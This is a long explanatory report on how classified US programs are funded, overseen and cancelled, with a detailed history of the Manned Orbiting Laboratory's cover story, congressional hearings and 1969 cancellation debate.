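# How Secret Government Programs Are Cancelled: The Manned Orbiting Laboratory, Other Cases, and the Question of a Secret AI Project

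## How secret programs are paid for, overseen and stopped

A secret government program is one whose purpose, cost or existence officials hide from the public and from most legislators. The United States has run many, including programs to build spy planes, reconnaissance satellites, stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb. Some ran for decades. The government cancelled others after spending heavily on them, and officially ended a few while the work continued elsewhere.

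Secrecy could make a government program easier or harder to cancel, because few people know enough about it to defend or attack it. The leading example of a cancelled secret program is the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, an Air Force space station with a hidden spying mission, which the Nixon administration ended in 1969. Writers on AI policy now cite cases like it when they ask whether anyone could halt a secret government AI project.

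### Where the money sits

The US Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not appropriated by law, so Congress votes money even for programs that most of its members have never heard of. An open budget lists this money as line items, which are separately named sums that legislators can see, debate and cut. In the classified budget, often called the black budget, officials hide the purpose of the money, and often the amount, from the public and most legislators. Much of this money appears in the published defense budget under lines labelled little more than "classified programs". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) puts the total under such lines at $89.9 billion, or 10.6 percent of the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2025, and cautions that the budget documents may not label all classified funding.

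Outside analysts can find some of the rest. *Classified Funding In The FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (2009), from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, explains the method for years when the Pentagon did not list classified lines. The analysts added up every line item in an account, compared the sum with the account's published total, and treated the gap as classified money. Then they added the lines that had only a code name (Link Plumeria, Black Light) or an uninformative title such as "Special Update Program". This gives an outsider a total and a rough idea of which service holds it, but doesn't show whether any single program within the total is late, useless or cancelled.

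The money for a secret program often sits in the budget of a service that doesn't spend it. For more than six decades, the Air Force's budget has carried billions of dollars for secret programs in other agencies, called "pass-through" funds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts the sum in the 2027 request at $52.3 billion, or 13.4 percent of the department's plan. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that the Air Force can neither alter nor manage this money (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2018). The Federation added that some of it may go to the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department. So the officials whose budget includes a secret program may have no power to cut it. In 2018 the committee tried to move the pass-through money into other accounts. The first Trump administration replied that the security implications needed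 further study, and the Congressional Research Service records that the enacted law contained no such provision.

Every year, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, must publish the total that Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the whole of the CIA and for the strategic intelligence work of other agencies. The total for fiscal year 2026, the latest available, is $78.1 billion, up from $73.3 billion the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Pentagon separately publishes a total for the Military Intelligence Program, which serves commanders in the field. A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) points out that no statute requires the Pentagon to do so. That total was $30.9 billion for 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's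 *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The two totals add up to $109 billion.

ODNI's press release *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) rules out disclosing any budget information beyond those totals, except for the few appropriations that are unclassified. Readers could not tell from the yearly totals whether a multi-billion-dollar satellite program had begun or ended.

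The detail goes to Congress in a classified annex, a secret companion to an open bill or committee report. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that the annex contains a schedule of the amounts for each activity, which the open bill incorporates by reference. The schedule then "has the legal status of public law" although the public cannot read it. The committee gives the annex to the appropriations committees of both houses and to the President. Any senator may read it, subject to the committee's rules, but has to know there is something worth looking for.

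### Who hears about it

Many of the Pentagon's most closely held projects are special access programs, which are open only to people approved by name, beyond the usual secret and top secret clearances. *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon’s Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, an article on the defense news site The War Zone, explains that "special access" is a set of rules about who gets in, not a higher level of classification. Managers may divide a program's secret information into compartments, each marked by a code word and open only to people admitted to it. People in one compartment may not know that others exist.

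The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programs, such as the B-21 bomber. Most of the B-21's funding is public, and only its technical details are secret. Officials may deny that an unacknowledged program exists, and they classify or hide its funding.

Congress wrote the main oversight rules in 1987, and they are now in title 10, section 119 of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon may not start a special access program until thirty days after it has notified the defense committees. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of each house and the appropriations subcommittees on defense. The section also calls for a yearly report with a short description of every program, its milestones, its cost so far and its expected cost over the next several years. For each new program, the Secretary of Defense must justify the special secrecy and identify existing programs with a similar mission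 or technology, which would help legislators looking for duplication. The Secretary must also give fourteen days' notice before changing a program's classification or making its secrets public, unless circumstances are exceptional.

This scheme has two weaknesses. Section 119 gives the committees thirty days to object to a new program but no veto, so to stop one they must rely on their power to refuse money. The editorial notes printed with the section also record that the requirement to submit annual reports terminated at the end of 2021, although the termination does not cover the thirty-day and fourteen-day rules.

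A program is "waived" when the Secretary leaves information about it out of the reports, which he may do case by case on finding that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reasons, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Counting the subcommittees, that is at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress. The War Zone instead lists the "Gang of Eight", which includes the party leaders of both houses, but the text of section 119 is the better authority and does not mention party leaders. As written, the waiver covers the reports but not the thirty-day notice, so the full committees should still hear that a waived program is about to start. Practice may differ, and The War Zone's reporter went through hundreds of pages of directives without being able to establish exactly how the Pentagon governs these programs.

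Reporting rules vary outside the Pentagon. Under another section of the U.S. Code, certain departments report their special access programs to congressional oversight committees. A 2022 law, now title 50, section 3348a of the U.S. Code, covers programs the older rules missed, including any similar sensitive program that an agency sets up at the President's direction. Agencies report these programs only to the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House. The law is stricter than section 119 in one respect, since an agency may not spend anything on such a program until the agency's head has briefed those four leaders.

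In this report, a "briefed member" is a legislator who has learned a secret program's real purpose from officials. Everyone else in Congress votes on the budget total. Ten minority-party senators on the Budget Committee complained in a letter that a reported $90 billion Pentagon spending plan had arrived in classified form, according to MyBaseGuide's *Budget Committee Senators Request Details on Classified DOD Budget Submittal*. The Congressional Research Service lists six committees with jurisdiction over classified defense budget lines, and the Budget Committee is not one of them.

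### Who can stop one

Five kinds of authority can end a secret program, and each needs to know something first.

The President can cancel an executive program without a vote or a hearing, but he first needs to know that it exists and what the country would lose without it. He learns both from advisers, and the best-informed advisers on a technical program are often the people running it.

The head of a department has much the same power to cancel programs within it, but can't cancel one without knowing it exists. In 1983 an internal audit found large discrepancies in the accounts of Yellow Fruit, an Army operation that provided security and counterintelligence for missions in Central America. A lieutenant colonel who had pretended to retire ran it from a front company about fifteen minutes' drive from the Pentagon. According to an Army War College study recounted by The War Zone, General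 John Wickham, the Army's Chief of Staff, and his deputy had not known about it. Yellow Fruit is an extreme case, though, and the Pentagon's training course cites it as a reason for the controls that followed.

The White House budget office (the Bureau of the Budget until 1970, now the Office of Management and Budget) can leave a program out of the President's budget request. To judge a program, its staff need to know the true cost and purpose. A cover story, meaning a false or partial public explanation, can mislead them. An examiner who believes that a spy satellite is a science mission will compare it with other science missions, which won't show whether the satellite is worth its cost.

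Appropriators, the legislators who write the spending bills, can refuse to fund a secret program. To do that, they have to find the sum and know what it buys, and the classified annex has to list it separately, because nobody can cut one program out of a lump sum. The committees also have to agree, since the appropriations committees may keep funding a program that the armed services and intelligence committees oppose.

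Courts are a weak check on secret programs. A judge acts only when somebody sues, and the plaintiff has to show a personal injury, which is difficult when the facts are secret. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer had no standing to sue for publication of the CIA's spending. Workers who had fallen ill at Area 51, the Air Force's secret test site in Nevada, sued in the 1990s to find out what chemicals they had breathed. President Clinton exempted the site from environmental disclosure laws. The plaintiffs in both cases ran into trouble even though they were seeking only information, not trying to stop a program.

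### What "cancelled" can mean

Closing a special access program involves its own procedure and paperwork. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Allegations Relating to the Security Controls on Two Air Force Programs* (1999) contains an unusually full record of the closure of Senior Year, the program built around the U-2 spy plane.

Senior Year took five years to lose its special access status. In July 1994 an Air Force official ordered a change to the program's security guide that removed the special access markings but kept ordinary secrecy in place. In 1995 the funding moved from a special access line to a regular reconnaissance line. The Air Force then transferred the inspection of contractors to the Pentagon's normal security service in two batches, the second in October 1997. On 1 March 1999 the Office of the Secretary of Defense notified Congress that it intended to disestablish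 the program. After a mandatory "silent response period", the Deputy Secretary of Defense gave his approval, and Senior Year formally ceased to be a special access program on 16 July 1999.

Senior Year's special secrecy ended in 1999, but the U-2 program continued under ordinary classification, and people in the program even wanted to keep the old name. The Air Force had already cancelled the major secret projects under Senior Year in 1995 and moved the last remaining one into another special access program in 1997. The statement "Senior Year has been shut down" would therefore have been misleading, because much of the work continued.

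The word "cancelled" hides the same ambiguity in larger cases, and it helps to separate three outcomes:

1. The work ends. Contractors stop, teams break up, and the hardware goes to storage or scrap.
2. The work continues covertly. Officials announce a cancellation, or Congress votes one, and part of the program survives in the classified budget. This is covert continuation.
3. The work moves to another agency, which takes over the people, the equipment or the mission, openly or in secret.

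The second and third can overlap. All three may look identical to outsiders, because each removes a line from a budget. To tell them apart, someone has to trace where the engineers, contracts and money went next, and only people with access to the receiving program can do that while it remains secret.

### Two opposed predictions

Secrecy arguably makes a program easier to stop. A president who cancels an open program takes back a public promise, usually in front of the voters whose jobs depend on it, but a secret program may involve no such promise. Its contractors still lose money, but they cannot fight the cancellation through advertisements or the local newspaper, and the representative whose district builds it may not know it exists. Officials cannot speak up either. Air & Space Forces Magazine observed in 2016 that nobody can discuss classified pass-through programs in press briefings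 or public testimony. The president therefore has few people to persuade. The War Zone argues that classification lets engineers take risks because a failure will not make headlines, and by the same logic it should make a failure easier to admit.

But a small circle can also protect a program. If the few people who decide like it, its opponents have nobody else to appeal to.

The opposite prediction starts from the fact that managers of a secret program control nearly everything their superiors know about it. A budget examiner can check an open program's official cost and schedule against reports from journalists, rival firms and university scientists, but may have only the managers' figures for a secret one. The War Zone mentions accusations that officials have classified programs partly to hide them from legislators and rival services who would try to cancel them, although it names no such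 program.

A theory of how Congress oversees agencies suggests the same conclusion. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two methods. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of what agencies do and look for trouble. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice trouble and complain, and legislators respond to the complaints. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because patrols use up a member's time, mostly on matters no voter cares about, while responding to a complaint helps a constituent, who may be grateful.

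Secrecy shuts out the outsiders who would otherwise alert Congress to a program's problems. Congress has to rely on its own monitoring, through section 119 reports and closed briefings, and members who work hard at this can't claim credit for it with voters. Many scientists learned of Timber Wind, a secret project for a nuclear-powered rocket, only when the government declassified details in 1992, and they were appalled. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called it "sheer scientific adventurism". The government spent $139 million on the project before giving it up. That is a small sum for the Pentagon, so the case is better evidence that secrecy delays outside criticism than that the delay is expensive.

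People who know about a secret program can report problems with it. The audit of Senior Year began because somebody complained to the Defense Hotline that the program still carried its special title after about four years with nothing special to protect, and the auditors found the complaint partly justified. The complaint had to come from someone who already had some knowledge of the program, so the fewer such people a program has, the less anyone should rely on one of them to report a problem.

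If the first prediction is right, secret programs should be cancelled quickly and quietly once a senior official turns against them. If the second is right, weak secret programs should outlast open ones of similar merit, and legislators who object should usually fail to stop them. Both could be true, since a program might be easy for a president to stop and nearly impossible for a senator. The evidence is also biased, because historians can study only programs that somebody leaked, announced or declassified, and a program that nobody managed to stop may well still be secret.

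## What the Manned Orbiting Laboratory was and what Congress was told

The Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) was an Air Force plan to keep two astronauts in orbit for 30 days at a time with a camera larger than any yet flown. MOL was only partly secret, though it is often called a black program. It had a budget line item under its own name, which officials had to defend before full congressional committees every year. They kept secret why they wanted the station and that Eastman Kodak was making the camera.

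Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced MOL at a press conference on 10 December 1963 and described it as "an experimental program, not related to a specific military mission." But eight days earlier, according to the program's official history, Kodak had begun a secret study of how well an astronaut could aim a high-resolution camera at targets on the ground. Carl Berger wrote the history from the program's secret files, and *The DORIAN Files Revealed* (Outzen, 2015) published it with light editing.

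Officials had diplomatic reasons for hiding MOL's reconnaissance mission. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 in 1960, and since then US policy had been to neither confirm nor deny that the country used spy satellites. President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, warned that Moscow might object to a manned spy station as it had to the U-2, or think the station carried bombs. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the spy-satellite agency whose own existence was then secret, put the mission into a security compartment called DORIAN.

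Johnson approved the program and announced it on television on 25 August 1965. He promised "new knowledge about what man is able to do in space" and did not mention a camera. In a memorandum the day before, McNamara had told him that the first goal was to photograph "significant targets" sharply enough for analysts to make out details less than a foot across.

The cover story led some people to suspect that MOL would carry something more dangerous than a camera. The *New York Times* called the decision "fantastic, terrifying", and the *Washington Post* worried that Air Force secrecy would alarm other countries. Two members of Congress feared a military race in space, and five wanted NASA to have the project. Within weeks, a Soviet colonel wrote in *Izvestia* that MOL would be suitable not only for reconnaissance but also as a command post and for intercepting satellites. In October the head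 of the Space Council's staff gave a speech denying that MOL was a weapon.

### The station, the camera and the crew

NRO's *MOL Backup Material for Congressional Hearings* (2015), a guide for witnesses at the 1969 budget hearings, briefly describes the station. A Titan IIIM rocket would lift the 30,000-pound spacecraft from Vandenberg, California, into a polar orbit, which would carry it over the whole earth. The crew would ride up in a modified NASA Gemini capsule and enter the laboratory through a hatch in the heat shield. The Air Force selected 17 pilots, but the only test flight, in November 1966, used a mock-up with no camera, as NASA's *55 Years Ago* recounts.

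The camera was a telescope pointed at the ground. A flat six-foot mirror would turn to follow the target and reflect its image onto a curved six-foot mirror. The curved mirror would send the light through smaller mirrors and lenses to film in the pressurized cabin. The system weighed about 6,400 pounds without film. From 80 nautical miles up, its field of view would be a circle only about 9,000 feet across, so it had to be aimed accurately.

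Each astronaut would have a zoom telescope for examining targets before the camera reached them. If clouds covered one target he could switch to another, and if he noticed unusual activity he could photograph it. He would also center the target, correct the tracking and adjust the focus. In simulator tests at Lockheed in 1964, operators found and centered a target in three to eight seconds, then removed nearly all of the image motion that would have blurred the picture.

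Some of Johnson's scientific advisers doubted that this work needed a person. Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, argued in August 1965 that existing technology could handle the aiming and steadying. The Air Force agreed to design a station that could fly with or without a crew. According to the history that Outzen edited, Air Force studies had concluded by early 1966 that the automatic version could match the manned one's resolution if it flew low enough. A crew would still be better at choosing targets and avoiding clouds, and the Air Force argued that having people aboard would shorten development. The public case for MOL, however, was that it would show what people could do in space.

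### The launch date recedes

Engineering work began in September 1966. The figures below come from the NRO guide.

| Date of plan | First manned launch | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1966 | December 1969 | $1.98 billion |
| June 1967 | December 1970 | $2.35 billion |
| December 1967 | August 1971 | $2.84 billion |
| July 1968 | December 1971 | $2.95 billion |
| December 1968 | Early 1972 | $3.04 billion |

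When engineering began, the first manned flight was scheduled for 39 months later. At the end of 1968 it was still about 38 months away, and the estimated cost had risen by half.

The camera proved harder to build than Kodak and the Air Force had expected, and the Vietnam War left less money for other defense programs. Each funding shortage made the program more expensive, because contractors had to keep their teams together longer. In 1968 a government-wide spending cut took $85 million from the next year's MOL funds, which delayed the launch by four months and added a little over $100 million to the program's total cost.

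By then the cost was drawing attention outside the government. In June 1968 *Congressional Quarterly* claimed to have found $10.8 billion of fat in the defense budget and named MOL as "ripe for cuts". A few days later General James Stewart, MOL's vice director, told a staff member of the Senate Appropriations Committee that if the year's money fell to $400 million, the Air Force would have "to publicly terminate the program and continue payload development in the black." The payload was the camera, and the program's managers were already talking about developing it in secret after a public cancellation, almost a year before MOL was actually cancelled.

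### Hearings about a program nobody could describe

Most of the legislators who asked about MOL in hearings did not know what it was for.

The House Committee on Science and Astronautics, which oversaw NASA, planned hearings for early 1966 on whether MOL duplicated NASA's work. The Air Force sent two officers to the California office of the committee's chairman, George Miller, to suggest that he not hold them. Miller insisted on a hearing but said he did not want to know MOL's mission. He and the Secretary of the Air Force, Harold Brown, then agreed on seven subjects the hearing could cover, including the rocket, life support and tracking stations.

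The hearing took place behind closed doors in February. Representative J. Edward Roush of Indiana asked what MOL was ultimately for and why NASA couldn't do it. General Bernard Schriever, the program's director, answered that the mission was military. Miller added that nobody needed to ask such a question "if you have confidence in the U.S. military." When William Ryan of New York raised the question again, Miller reminded him that the committee would not inquire into the mission.

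Florida's delegation was harder to satisfy. Its members wanted MOL to fly from Cape Kennedy, where the Air Force already had a $154 million launch facility, and they asked why it needed to launch from California into a polar orbit. A large part of the reason was that a polar orbit passed over the Soviet Union and China. Senator Spessard Holland, who sat on both the Space and Appropriations committees, repeatedly asked John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, to explain. Foster would say only that the program required a polar orbit. Holland replied that he could be trusted with the information as safely as Foster could.

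The cover story survived. NASA backed the Air Force, the Florida protest faded by spring, and Congress gave MOL $50 million more than Johnson had requested for the following fiscal year.

But some members resented how little they were told, and in 1967 this may have cost the program money. MOL needed $50 million more than the President had requested, and Brown and the Air Force Chief of Staff asked the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee for it but did not get it. According to the history Outzen edited, Earl Morgan, counsel to one of the subcommittees, gave two reasons. Foster had already testified that the President's request was enough, and the subcommittee was "tired of getting the idiot's treatment" on MOL. The full committee's chief counsel also said that the tight security was causing problems there. The launch date slipped again. This is the clearest case before 1969 of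 secrecy hurting MOL's funding, though Foster's testimony alone might have been enough to defeat the request.

### The 1969 hearing guide

The MOL office tried to manage this problem with its guide for the 1969 hearings. White pages held ordinary information, up to the normal top secret level, and yellow pages covered the reconnaissance mission. Witnesses were not supposed to use the yellow pages in a hearing, but had them so that their public answers would not contradict the secret facts, and for private talks with briefed members.

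When officials disclosed any secret reconnaissance project to a committee, they told the chairman first and asked him to name as few others as he could. They normally recommended the senior member of the minority party and the chief counsel. The NRO guide lists 34 legislators (13 senators and 21 representatives), about 6 percent of Congress, who had learned at least something about MOL's real mission. Miller was on the list by then, but Holland and James Fulton were not. Fulton was the senior Republican on Miller's committee, and the MOL office considered him "a constant and vociferous critic". The list includes four Democrats from that committee and no Republicans.

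Before a hearing, General Stewart usually went over the program with the cleared staff and any briefed members who wanted a review. During the hearing, the chairman, the briefed members and the chief counsel tried to steer questions away from the camera. The MOL office thought this had "worked quite well", though it was awkward for the witnesses. The legislators best able to challenge MOL in committee were therefore helping to keep the program's purpose out of the discussion.

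The arrangement had already failed once, during the 1968 budget sessions, when somebody accidentally gave the Senate Appropriations Committee's military subcommittee a brief description of the camera. The guide doesn't identify the speaker and says only that "appropriate security measures" covered the lapse.

In early 1969 cleared staff members from both houses warned that MOL was getting harder to justify to full committees without mentioning reconnaissance. They understood the need for secrecy but thought that the program might need a stronger defense that year. The guide therefore gave witnesses a script in three stages:

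1. In prepared statements and routine answers, they would say that MOL was meant to develop defense technology and to learn what people could do in space. They could add that it carried no weapons and would provide a useful "Defense support function".
2. If a committee pressed for more, the witness would ask to go off the record and tell any government liaison staff not to take notes. He would then call MOL a "surveillance" system with a highly classified "earth sensor" and access to the entire world. He would avoid identifying the sensor if he could.
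3. If the committee still insisted, he would speak to the chairman privately and ask him to divert the questions. Should that fail, the witness would have the room cleared and the names of everyone present recorded. Only then would he describe the camera, in lay terms, and explain that one mission might photograph as many as 2,500 Soviet and Chinese targets.

The third stage was stricter for committees other than Armed Services and Appropriations. The witness was to explain that the chairmen of those committees strictly limited access, and suggest consulting them first. Fulton sat on one of the other committees, so he would have needed his own chairman's cooperation and probably that of others.

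The explanation for the rising cost also came in two versions. The white pages attributed the delays to trouble with "experimental hardware" and a decision to fly more advanced versions of it. The yellow pages made clear that the hardware was the camera. A legislator who heard only the first version could reasonably conclude that the Air Force was paying an extra billion dollars for more advanced experiments.

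### The charge that MOL duplicated NASA's work

To people who did not know about its camera, MOL looked much like a project NASA was already planning. In late 1964 Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Senate Space Committee, urged Johnson to cancel MOL and spend the money on a space station built from Apollo equipment. He estimated that this would save $1 billion over five years. Anderson was not briefed on DORIAN until January 1966.

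Secrecy also distorted the study that was supposed to settle the matter. The Pentagon asked NASA whether Apollo spacecraft could carry MOL's experiments, but withheld the main one, a large telescope. Michael Yarymovych, a NASA official working with the MOL office, learned about the telescope and said his colleagues were "just wasting their time". The Air Force then briefed several of them, but they could not use the information in their report. In May 1965 NASA reported that a slightly modified Apollo could meet all of MOL's requirements.

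The report did little visible damage to MOL, because NASA could not supply the rockets in time and the Apollo version would have cost an estimated $6.9 billion for ten years of 30-day flights, compared with $5.0 billion for MOL. But the report left on record an official finding of duplication that several of the people involved knew was wrong.

By 1969 MOL was being compared with NASA's Orbital Workshop, which later flew as Skylab. The yellow pages gave two reasons the workshop could not do MOL's job. The first was altitude. The workshop would normally fly no lower than 150 nautical miles, while MOL would come down to about 70 over its targets. At the workshop's height, the camera would do no better than the best automatic satellites already in use. The second reason was that NASA's planned orbits missed the areas the Air Force wanted to photograph. In an open hearing, a witness could say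 that the workshop couldn't fly low enough but couldn't explain why MOL had to fly so low. The MOL office conceded that the suspicion of duplication "cannot be satisfactorily rebutted in unclassified terms." It listed that suspicion, along with cost and delay, among the reasons support had weakened in the Armed Services and Appropriations committees.

The cover story weakened MOL, but less than it might seem. Through fiscal year 1968, Congress never gave MOL less than the President requested. The $85 million reduction for 1969 was part of a wider cut, and the Pentagon agreed to it. Up to the end of 1968, the camera and the war budget delayed MOL far more than the belief that NASA could do the job.

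Officials who knew MOL's secret purpose did not always support it. In March 1968 NRO officials briefed George Mahon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, on Gambit-3, an unmanned spy satellite whose pictures had a resolution of 13 to 15 inches. Mahon remarked that "we ought to be able to slip the MOL." Two months later the CIA reported that MOL's photographs would be useful but would not significantly change any of its important estimates of Soviet or Chinese forces. The agency's director, Richard Helms, doubted that the photographs were worth the cost.

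A Pentagon group disagreed. It concluded that sharper pictures would give more accurate estimates of how well foreign weapons performed, sometimes years earlier, and that this would be very valuable to the Pentagon in deciding which weapons to buy. However, the group was not really independent, because it included representatives of the MOL office.

The critics who thought MOL duplicated NASA's workshop were mistaken, largely because of the cover story. The officials who thought it added too little to Gambit-3 had a much better case. If the Air Force had told all of Congress what MOL was for, it could have answered the first objection, but many more legislators could then have raised the second.

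## How the Manned Orbiting Laboratory was cancelled in 1969

When Richard Nixon took office on 20 January 1969, the officials who knew about MOL's camera still disagreed about whether it was worth its price. In December 1968, John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had recommended spending at least $575 million on MOL in the fiscal year beginning in July. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, replied that the Pentagon's study was "overly optimistic" about what the photographs would add. Nixon kept both men in their jobs, and the disagreement continued.

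Carl Berger's official history is again the fullest account of the next five months. In his preface, Berger (1970) thanked several MOL managers for their help, and he plainly regretted the program's end. But he also quoted its opponents' memoranda at length, so readers can judge their case.

### The budget director's objection

MOL's managers had reason to expect help from the new Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird. As a congressman, he had prepared a committee minority report criticizing McNamara for underfunding MOL.

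His deputy, David Packard, was harder to predict. The Air Force at first had only 20 or 30 minutes to brief him. Ivan Selin, an analyst who had stayed on from the Johnson administration, had already told him that MOL's photographs did not matter much to the Pentagon, or that if they did, it could get them far more cheaply. Foster and Alexander Flax, the NRO's director, asked for a longer session, and Packard set aside Saturday, 8 February. General Stewart, MOL's vice director, presented the case, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency was among those who backed him. MOL officials later heard that Packard's reaction was "reasonably favorable".

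Five days later Robert Mayo, the new director of the Bureau of the Budget, sent Packard a long paper that drew on information from the CIA. He argued that unmanned systems, including Gambit-3 and satellites that intercepted radio signals, already gave the Pentagon what it needed to plan its forces, or soon would. Gambit-3 was still improving, and Mayo thought it "highly questionable" that a marginal gain in sharpness was worth MOL's "huge cost".

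Mayo and his staff evidently knew MOL's secret purpose, since they compared it with another spy satellite. The cover story had led many legislators to compare it mistakenly with NASA's space station.

Laird wanted to take $3 billion out of Johnson's last defense budget, but at first he saved only about $20 million on MOL, by dropping two planned unmanned flights and adding a manned one. On 6 March Packard told Foster to go ahead with four manned flights and $556 million for the year. The Bureau refused to treat that decision as final. It believed that "the proper decision is to terminate the whole program", and Mayo prepared to take the question to Nixon.

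Disputes of this kind went to the President in a single paper that set out both sides. The Bureau argued that by fiscal year 1972 Gambit-3 would show most of what any photograph could reveal about important weapons. It said existing satellites could detect changes in how the Soviet Union deployed its missiles. The improvements hardest for an arms treaty's inspectors to catch, such as better accuracy or a different warhead, would be difficult to see even in sharper pictures, it said. The Bureau also doubted, based on experience with Gambit-3, that MOL's camera would perform as well as the Air Force promised.

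The Pentagon answered that MOL's photographs would make estimates of foreign weapons several times more accurate and would do so two to three years sooner than all other sources combined. It cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By its account, President Kennedy hesitated to act on pictures from a U-2 but acted once low-flying aircraft brought back better ones.

The Bureau had the stronger argument on arms control, because a camera can't photograph the inside of a missile. The Pentagon's point about new weapons was more persuasive, but Mayo was asking about money, and the Pentagon gave no figure for what earlier and better estimates would save.

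### Pressure from Congress and the press

Public critics were also attacking MOL, mostly for the wrong reason. In "How the Pentagon Can Save $9 Billion", published in *The Washington Monthly*, Robert Benson called it "a carbon copy" of NASA's work and ranked it "dead last" among national priorities. Benson had worked in the Pentagon comptroller's office, but either he had not known about the camera or he could not mention it. On 26 February, Representative John Brademas of Indiana put the article into the *Congressional Record*.

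In March Nixon announced Safeguard, a plan to protect American missile bases with interceptor missiles, and it became the main target of people who wanted to cut military spending. Some senators in Nixon's own party vowed to fight it. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, named 15 other defense programs, including MOL, as places to save money.

Stewart spent February and March telling selected legislators and their staff what MOL was really for. Representative Durward Hall of Missouri urged him to release more information, because members who didn't know the purpose might judge the program unfavorably. John Blandford, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, knew the purpose and was still unimpressed. He said the United States "could buy the Kremlin" for $3 billion, and that he could not support MOL if it was strictly for reconnaissance.

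Stewart did better with a group from the Senate Armed Services Committee. He showed them a satellite photograph of a Soviet submarine with its missiles exposed. The photograph showed details a foot across, and his audience could see that a sharper one would reveal more about the missiles. Edward Braswell, a Senate staff member who had missed the photograph, told Stewart afterwards that MOL needed "an unbiased, objective, well informed champion". Secrecy made such a champion hard to find, because nearly everyone who was well informed about MOL worked for the program, for a competing one, or for the officials deciding between them.

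### HEXAGON against MOL

On 2 April Laird told the House Armed Services Committee that he was reducing the MOL request to $525 million. A week later Nixon went over the joint paper with Mayo and cut the figure to $360 million. He also decided to cancel HEXAGON, an unmanned spy satellite that was still in development and had strong CIA support.

HEXAGON and MOL competed for money more than for targets. HEXAGON would photograph wide areas, with a best resolution of two to three feet, so that analysts could search them for anything new. MOL would take close-ups of places analysts already wanted to examine, and its competitor for that work was Gambit-3.

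Helms persuaded Nixon to put off HEXAGON's cancellation for two weeks, according to the space historian Dwayne Day (2012), and then he and Packard formally objected to it. Packard was defending a satellite that threatened MOL, whose budget he had approved a month earlier.

On 21 April, 12 days after Nixon's decision, Mayo sent him another memorandum, suggesting that he consider doing the opposite by keeping HEXAGON and cancelling MOL. This would save about the same amount, both in the coming year and over five years. Mayo thought the switch might also help "politically" (he underlined the word), because HEXAGON would reassure members of Congress who worried about whether the country could police an arms treaty. He judged MOL's intelligence value "the more questionable" of the two. A MOL mission would cost about $150 million, compared with $23 million for a Gambit-3 mission.

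Berger gives Mayo the main role in this reversal, while Day describes the appeal by Helms and Packard. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since HEXAGON's sponsors objected and Mayo found a way for Nixon to satisfy them without giving up the savings.

Mayo relied on Helms as a neutral judge of MOL, but Helms was not neutral, because his agency had its own satellite to protect. Still, Helms had put his doubts about MOL in writing by March 1968, more than a year before Nixon had to choose between the two programs, so competition for money cannot fully explain those doubts.

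### What the choices would have cost

Stewart expected to lose. By 15 April he was drafting letters for Laird to tell the committee chairmen that MOL was over. That month he also circulated a draft in which Laird would advise Nixon to cancel the public program and put its camera into a secret unmanned satellite.

The most detailed comparison of the choices is in a memorandum from Laird to Nixon dated 28 April, *Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL)* (1969), now among the NRO's declassified papers. It is the third draft, and there is no sign that Nixon saw this version. Air Force Secretary Seamans worked on it with Stewart and Under Secretary John McLucas. All three wanted to save MOL, which makes the figures that count against it more believable.

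| | Manned and unmanned flights (plan before March) | Manned flights only (current plan) | MOL camera in a new unmanned satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost remaining | $1,236 million | $1,045 million | $680 million |
| Cost per launch | $130–140 million manned, $110 million unmanned | $130–140 million | $67–73 million |
| Needed in fiscal year 1970 | $576 million | $590 million | $175 million |
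| First operational launch | April 1972 | January 1972 | January 1973 |
| Mature system | October 1974 | July 1973 | July 1975 |
| Soviet-bloc and Chinese targets photographed per year | not given | 7,300 | 5,650 |
| High-value, time-sensitive targets per year | not given | 725 | 225 |

The target figures assume two launches a year, which would cost $270 million with a crew and $140 million without one. Each photographed target would cost about $37,000 from the manned station and $25,000 from the unmanned satellite. Astronauts would add 1,650 targets a year for another $130 million, or almost $79,000 for each additional target. But the crew would photograph 500 more of the targets that analysts most wanted, such as a missile on its launch pad or a silo during loading.

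The drafters also wrote that with a crew, the average photograph would be at least 10 percent sharper, and the astronauts could choose between color and black-and-white film and describe about 25 more targets a day by radio. They admitted that they could not put a dollar value on any of these benefits.

They also warned that the unmanned satellite might be harder to build than the table suggests. Its automatic devices would have to aim the camera and cancel out the motion of the ground below. Engineers might not be able to fully test one of these devices, the image velocity sensor, before flight, because the varied scenes it would view from orbit were hard to reproduce on the ground. The $680 million estimate assumed few problems in fitting the camera to a spacecraft designed for HEXAGON. When Foster's staff revised the figures in early June, the estimate for the unmanned satellite rose to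 between $845 million and $1,045 million, according to NRO's *MOL Decision* (1969). The estimate for the manned station also rose, to $1,295 million, because a $525 million budget would slow the work.

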